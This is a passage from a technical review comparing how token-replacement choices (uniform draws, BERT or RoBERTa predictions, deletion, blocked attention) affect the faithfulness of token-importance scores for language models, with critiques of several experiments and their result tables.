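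The importance methods ranked similarly with different editors, even for the general-purpose model, where the other ways of altering text gave conflicting rankings. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on the choice of editor, but the editors were two Pythia models and GPT-J, all from the research group EleutherAI and trained on the same large text collection. A similar ranking with an editor from another model family would be stronger evidence.

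This kind of grading is also biased because the editor is given the label it should produce, so it can add new evidence instead of only removing the old. If an importance method wrongly gives a comma a high score, the editor may replace the comma with "not" and change the prediction. The method would then get a good grade even though the classifier did not depend on the comma. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn of a related risk, that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model. They also note that generating long texts takes a lot of computation, and they tested this kind of grading only on classification.

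### When the overlap is harmless

Low importance scores are less reliable than high ones when the proposer is related to the tested model, because the relationship can hide the model's dependence on a token. A high score still reflects a real change in output. If replacing "great" with a natural alternative reliably lowers the probability of a positive label, the classifier is responding to that change, whichever model suggested the alternative. A tester who finds a low score should repeat the test with an unrelated proposer before concluding that the token does not matter.

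Overlap is also harmless when the question is about the model's own expectations. Shilpika and colleagues weight the possible replacements by the tested model's own probabilities for that position. A next-token model does not give these directly, because they also depend on the text after the token, so the researchers obtain them with Bayes' rule:

$$q(v \mid x_{-i}) = \frac{P(v \mid x_{<i})\; P(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v)}{\sum_{u \in V} P(u \mid x_{<i})\; P(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, u)}$$

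Here $x_{<i}$ and $x_{>i}$ are the parts of the prompt before and after token $i$. A token gets a high probability if it fits the earlier text and makes the later text likely. In a prompt about a "police officer", a small Llama model gave "customs" and "security" much higher probabilities than "police". That preference is part of what the method is meant to reveal, whereas probabilities from BERT would describe BERT's expectations.

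Tokens that are predictable from context still score near zero, as they do under the ordinary MLM filter. To interpret these scores, Shilpika and colleagues calculate the entropy of the replacement probabilities, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. When a score is near zero, low entropy suggests that the rest of the prompt already supplies the token's information, while high entropy suggests that the token could vary widely without affecting the response.

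## What experiments comparing the replacements found

Few researchers have directly compared sources of replacement tokens, and most of those comparisons used models released between 2018 and 2022. Some measured something other than token importance, such as a classifier's accuracy on damaged text.

### Uniform draws and RoBERTa's predictions

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, made the most direct comparison of the uniform and MLM filters. Their method estimates which tokens in a prompt a next-token model depends on when it predicts a particular word. It starts by giving every token a random importance score, then repeats three steps:

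1. Pick 30% of the prompt's tokens at random and replace them.
2. Measure how far the probability of the predicted word falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others, by an amount that grows with the fall. If the probability rises, do the opposite.

The process stops once replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores leaves the predicted word among the model's three most probable tokens.

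The standard version of Zhao and Shan's method uses RoBERTa to generate the replacements. In an appendix, they also tried uniform draws from the vocabulary and random tokens with the same part of speech as the original. They tested three GPT models and three OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

They graded the importance scores in two ways. Comprehensiveness is how far the output moves when the grader damages the high-scoring tokens most. Sufficiency is how well the output holds up when the grader damages those tokens least. The grader damages a token by setting a random part of its embedding to zero, so it uses neither source of replacements. In both cases higher is better, and zero means no better than random scores:

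| Model | Steps, RoBERTa | Steps, uniform | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness, uniform | Sufficiency, RoBERTa | Sufficiency, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 354M | 244 | 4,041 | 2.27 | 5.58 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 239 | 4,379 | 5.11 | 8.17 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| GPT-J 6B | 364 | 3,126 | 2.74 | 6.91 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| OPT 350M | 108 | 3,776 | 3.14 | 3.95 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
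| OPT 1.3B | 265 | 4,291 | 4.66 | 7.51 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| OPT 6.7B | 259 | 4,878 | 7.49 | 9.43 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Uniform draws gave higher comprehensiveness in all six models. They did better on sufficiency in only four, and by less than 0.05 in two of those four.

Matching the part of speech did not clearly help, although it should make the altered text more grammatical. It gave lower comprehensiveness than uniform draws in all six models and lower than RoBERTa draws in five, but it had the highest sufficiency in three.

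### Whether the stopping rule favours RoBERTa

Zhao and Shan say the two alternatives performed poorly and often took thousands of steps to pass the check. But the check probably favours RoBERTa, because in the main description of the method RoBERTa also fills in the 70% of tokens that the check replaces. Zhao and Shan do not say whether they changed this for the other versions.

If each version was checked with its own replacements, the check was much harder for the uniform version to pass. Prompts in one of the paper's datasets average 36 tokens, so the check replaces about 25 and keeps 11. If RoBERTa restored a third of the 25, the model's input would contain 19 of the original tokens, with plausible words between them. With uniform draws, the input would contain 11 original tokens scattered among word fragments and code, and the model might fail to predict the right word even if the importance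 scores were perfect.

If every version used RoBERTa for the check, the difficulty was more equal, but the check still favored the RoBERTa version because it matched how that version produced its scores.

The step limit makes the counts harder to interpret. The paper gives the limit as 3,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, but it reports averages above 4,000, which are possible only with the higher limit. In the largest OPT model, the uniform version averaged 4,878 steps, so most of its runs probably reached the limit without passing the check. The step counts therefore show how hard the check was to pass rather than how quickly the scores became accurate.

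Zhao and Shan also graded the scores every 50 steps and report that the scores levelled off much earlier with RoBERTa. This is better evidence that RoBERTa saves computation, though its predictions require extra runs.

The better comprehensiveness results for uniform draws are also hard to interpret, because the uniform version ran for 9 to 35 times as many steps, depending on the model. Its scores therefore came from many more random replacements and should have been less noisy. A fair comparison would give each version the same number of steps or the same amount of computation.

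The grades are noisy too. With RoBERTa on the smallest GPT-2 model, comprehensiveness ranged from 1.48 to 4.01 depending on the share of tokens replaced, the step limit and the number of runs. Two rows in the table of these results list identical settings but give 2.17 and 1.48. A lead in a single model would therefore be weak evidence that one source is better, though a lead in all six is more convincing. If the models were independent and neither source had an advantage, a given source would lead in all six only once in 64 times. However, the models come from only two families, so they may not be independent.

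Comprehensiveness may also partly reflect a model's sensitivity to strange inputs. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers also trained on altered text. With the same random search for important tokens, comprehensiveness was lower for the classifiers trained on altered text on all five datasets, by up to 24 percentage points. A partly zeroed embedding and a uniform draw are both unlike ordinary text, so scores based on uniform draws might do well on Zhao and Shan's measure partly for this reason.

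Their results are still evidence against the assumption that fluent replacements always give more faithful scores. But they come from replacing about a third of the prompt at once, so they may not apply to a test that replaces only the target token.

### BERT's predictions and deletion

In 2021, Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with leave-one-out using BERT-based classifiers. Each method did best on the test that altered text the same way the method did, so they also used three other tests.

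One was the remove-and-retrain test on film reviews, in which they either deleted the highest-scoring words or replaced them with BERT's predictions. Accuracy was 92.6% with no words altered. These are the average accuracies of five retrained classifiers, where lower is better:

| Words altered | Grading rule | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deletion | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
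| 20% | Deletion | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | Deletion | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |
| 10% | BERT | 76.8% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | BERT | 72.0% | 71.6% | 88.2% |
| 30% | BERT | 67.6% | 67.7% | 85.2% |

Both methods were far better than choosing words at random, and they performed almost equally well. Leave-one-out had a statistically significant lead only when the researchers deleted 10% of the words (p = 0.037). That lead would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. The results are best read as a tie, even when BERT's predictions replaced the words during grading.

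Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. They used F1, which combines the share of the method's highlighted words that people had marked with the share of people's marked words that the method highlighted. Leave-one-out had a higher F1 on all three datasets. The gap was small on film reviews (0.534 versus 0.519) but large on reading comprehension (0.232 versus 0.093).

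This test measures plausibility, so it cannot show which method is more faithful. The reading-comprehension result also depends on people having marked whole sentences, which puts a method that highlights only a few words at a disadvantage. Input marginalization highlighted 6% of the tokens, compared with 27% for leave-one-out and 16% for people.

For the third test, the researchers gave the classifier's last layer new random weights. An importance score that reflects what the classifier learned should change when this happens. They repeated the test with three randomised versions of each classifier:

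| Result after randomising the last layer | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that changed sign, film reviews | 71% | 62% |
| Scores that changed sign, sentence pairs | 56% | 50% |
| Average change in score, film reviews | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average change in score, sentence pairs | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Input marginalization's scores changed less on every measure, as expected from a method that scores predictable words near zero. Smaller scores have less room to change, which could explain part of the gap on film reviews. This explains the gap on sentence pairs poorly, because the scores there had an average size of 0.15 for both methods.

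This is the strongest of the three results against input marginalization, because it does not depend on people's judgements or on a newly trained classifier. It shows that the scores depend too little on the classifier, but not which words they get wrong. Pham and colleagues kept the original word among BERT's candidates, so none of these tests shows how the method would perform with that word removed.

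### Replacing many words at once

Fluent replacements may help little with single words because deleting one word often does little harm. Pham and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when they altered the text in different ways:

| Alteration | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
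| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

They conclude that a single deletion does not make the text strange enough to need repair. But accuracy is a crude measure of this, because a classifier's probability can fall from 0.98 to 0.89 without changing the predicted label, as in the comma example from the film review. A shift of that size can still distort an importance score.

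The last row describes the altered texts that LIME uses. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to estimate each word's effect. Pham and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text and compared ordinary LIME with a version in which BERT filled each gap with its most probable word.

They then repeated the remove-and-retrain test on film reviews. As before, lower accuracy is better:

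| Words altered | Deletion, LIME | Deletion, LIME with BERT | BERT replacement, LIME | BERT replacement, LIME with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

The version of LIME with BERT did better than ordinary LIME in every comparison, including three more where a BERT trained further on film reviews supplied the replacements for grading. The deletion results are the most convincing, because ordinary LIME did worse even though the grading altered the text the same way it does.

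When the researchers deleted 20% or 30% of the words, leave-one-out still did better than both versions of LIME, with accuracies of 68.9% and 67.9%. BERT's replacements also slightly reduced LIME's agreement with people's highlights, from an F1 of 0.568 to 0.557.

Filling LIME's gaps with the BERT trained further on film reviews worked better than filling them with ordinary BERT in five of the nine retraining comparisons and worse in four. A model that predicts the data better therefore did not reliably produce better importance scores.

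### Accuracy after removing random words

Hase and colleagues also altered many words at once in 2021, but they measured how much each kind of alteration disturbed the classifier. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews, and the same numbers on sentence pairs. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

- deleting the tokens;
- using the mask token;
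- setting their embeddings to zero;
- blocking the model's attention to them;
- averaging the classifier's output over predictions from BERT or RoBERTa.

The classifiers stayed most accurate with the mask token and with blocked attention. The better of these two methods beat the third-best by at most 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Averaging over predictions regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, although it should produce the most natural text, and it was more than ten times slower.

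Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered text is to the classifier, which makes sense for blanks but is doubtful for real words. Suppose "great" and "fun" are removed from "The film was great fun." and the proposer fills the gaps to make "The film was very bad." The new sentence is ordinary, and a good classifier should label it negative. But that label would count as an error because the original label was positive.

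The low accuracy therefore does not prove that the predictions produced strange text. The proposer may have added evidence for another label, or its predictions may have become poor with so many words missing. The researchers used only ten samples for each average, but this probably matters less, because ten gave slightly better accuracy than 25, 50 or 100 in a preliminary test.

This may also explain why BERT's replacements did badly here but helped LIME. Hase and colleagues measured whether a classifier kept its accuracy on altered text, while Pham and colleagues measured whether the resulting scores identified informative words. A replacement that reverses a label lowers accuracy but can still help LIME, because it shows that the missing words affected the output.

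Training the classifiers on both original and altered text raised their accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between the four methods other than averaging. The largest remaining gap reported was 2.2 points.

### Predictable and random tokens in pretraining

In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a comparison of predictable and random tokens in language model training. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict each token and then uses it as context to predict later tokens. The researchers separated these two roles by replacing about 10% of the training tokens, changing each one only as a prediction target or only as context.

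The random replacements were uniform draws. The predictable ones came from a small next-token model, mostly from the words it ranked between 10th and 50th. The researchers then used the average surprisal per token to measure how well the trained models predicted clean text.

Predictable replacements did less harm than random ones as prediction targets, by 0.06 to 0.09 across the SmolLM2 and Qwen3 models, but more harm as context, by 0.04 to 0.07. The pattern held for models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, whether they were new or already had some training.

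A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to give less weight to context that is obviously wrong, but not to a wrong word that looks right. In support of this, when the researchers marked the predictable replacements in the input as unreliable, about 40% of the harm disappeared.

The finding applies only indirectly to importance tests, which don't change the model's weights and measure how one output changes. The predictable words also came from a model that used only the preceding text, so the finding doesn't show that BERT's predictions change a trained model's output more than uniform draws do.

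Yuan and colleagues also tested finished models, which is more relevant. They replaced 32 consecutive tokens in human text and measured how much GPT-2's surprisal at the next human token increased. It rose by 6.4 after uniform draws, by 8.7 after text that GPT-2 had sampled freely, and by 9.6 after text in which GPT-2 always chose its most probable token. The three replacements ranked in the same order with SmolLM2.

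Fluent text can therefore change a prediction more than nonsense does, probably because it makes the model predict a different continuation. But the same model generated the replacement text and scored what followed, and replacing 32 tokens is very different from replacing one.

In a smaller check, the researchers replaced single tokens at 128 positions for each kind of replacement and measured how well a finished SmolLM2 model predicted the next 16 tokens. They ranked each replacement against other candidates for the same position. On average, predictable tokens ranked at the 48th percentile and random ones at the 53rd, with no statistically clear difference.

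This experiment is much closer to an importance test than the training experiment is. It suggests that a token chosen only to fit the preceding text may disturb later predictions about as much as a uniform draw does. It does not measure how far the model's whole distribution moved, and 128 positions are too few to rule out a small difference between the two.

### Levels and rankings

Changing the replacement can change scores without changing their order. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* for a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They used Shapley values to score how strongly each answer followed the text instead of the image.

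To calculate the scores, they had to remove parts of the input. They tested six ways of doing so with Qwen3-VL-4B on 100 yes-or-no questions about images. They first removed the whole image in each way and calculated the KL divergence from the model's answer when it received only text. A small divergence means that the method comes close to truly removing the image. They also calculated how closely each method's scores matched the ranking of the 100 examples under blocked attention:

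| Way of removing input | KL divergence from the text-only answer | Average score | Rank correlation with blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | 0.37 | −0.330 | – |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 | −0.439 | 0.986 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.608 | 0.947 |
| Black patches | 2.72 | −0.570 | 0.986 |
| Grey patches | 3.27 | −0.426 | 0.971 |
| Blurred patches | 3.14 | −0.363 | 0.982 |

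The average score was nearly twice as large in magnitude with the average embedding as with blocked attention, but the ranking of examples hardly changed. This supports comparing scores only from the same method. It is weaker evidence about the ranking of tokens within one text, because the correlations compare whole examples. The three methods that change image patches also used blocked attention for missing words, which made their results more alike. None of the six methods draws a replacement from a vocabulary or a language model.

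*SyntaxShap* (2024) graded several explanation methods for text by removing the tokens that each method rated unimportant, either by blocking attention to them or by replacing them with uniform draws. The choice of removal method made little difference for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2, uniform draws gave slightly lower faithfulness, but the ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same.

Rankings are not always this stable. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that different ways of altering the text gave conflicting rankings for a general-purpose Gemma model, and Pham and colleagues found that the order reversed between deleting tokens and replacing them with BERT's predictions. *SyntaxShap* compared only two grading rules, neither of which uses a masked language model (MLM), so it does not show that a ranking would stay the same after switching to the MLM filter.

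Comparisons between tested models are even less safe. Crothers and colleagues found that models respond differently to repeated masking, which undermines comparisons of faithfulness across models. In Zhao and Shan's results, for example, comprehensiveness with uniform draws was 9.43 in the largest OPT model and 3.95 in the smallest. This difference does not show that the importance scores were more faithful in the larger model.

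### Which filters researchers have compared

The experiments cover only some of the possible comparisons:

| Study | Replacements compared | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Shan | Uniform draws, RoBERTa's predictions, tokens with the same part of speech | Faithfulness of importance scores |
| Pham and colleagues | BERT's or RoBERTa's predictions, deletion, fixed blanks | Quality of importance scores |
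| Hase and colleagues | BERT's or RoBERTa's predictions, deletion, fixed blanks, blocked attention | Accuracy on altered text |
| *SyntaxShap* | Uniform draws, blocked attention | Grades of explanation methods |
| Yuan and colleagues | Uniform draws, a next-token model's predictions | Prediction of unaltered text |
| Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues | Fixed embeddings, altered image patches, blocked attention | Reliance on text instead of images |

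Only Zhao and Shan compared the uniform and MLM filters as ways to produce importance scores. None of the six studies included the frequent-token filter. Kim and colleagues came closest by comparing uniform, frequency-based and BERT weights, but they weighted the whole vocabulary instead of using a list of frequent tokens. They also judged the frequency weights only from example sentences.

A direct test of all three filters would not be difficult. *How Perturbations Propagate* pairs each token substitution in an adversarial attack with a uniform draw at the same position, so differences between positions cannot affect the comparison. Researchers could pair the three filters in the same way, excluding the original token from each and using the same number of draws for each.

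An importance test could also separate the effect of a token's frequency from the effect of how well it fits the sentence. Yuan and colleagues did something similar in one experiment by choosing well-fitting and badly fitting replacements from the same frequency group. With this control, the test could show whether common words give more faithful scores because they are common or only because they are more likely to fit.
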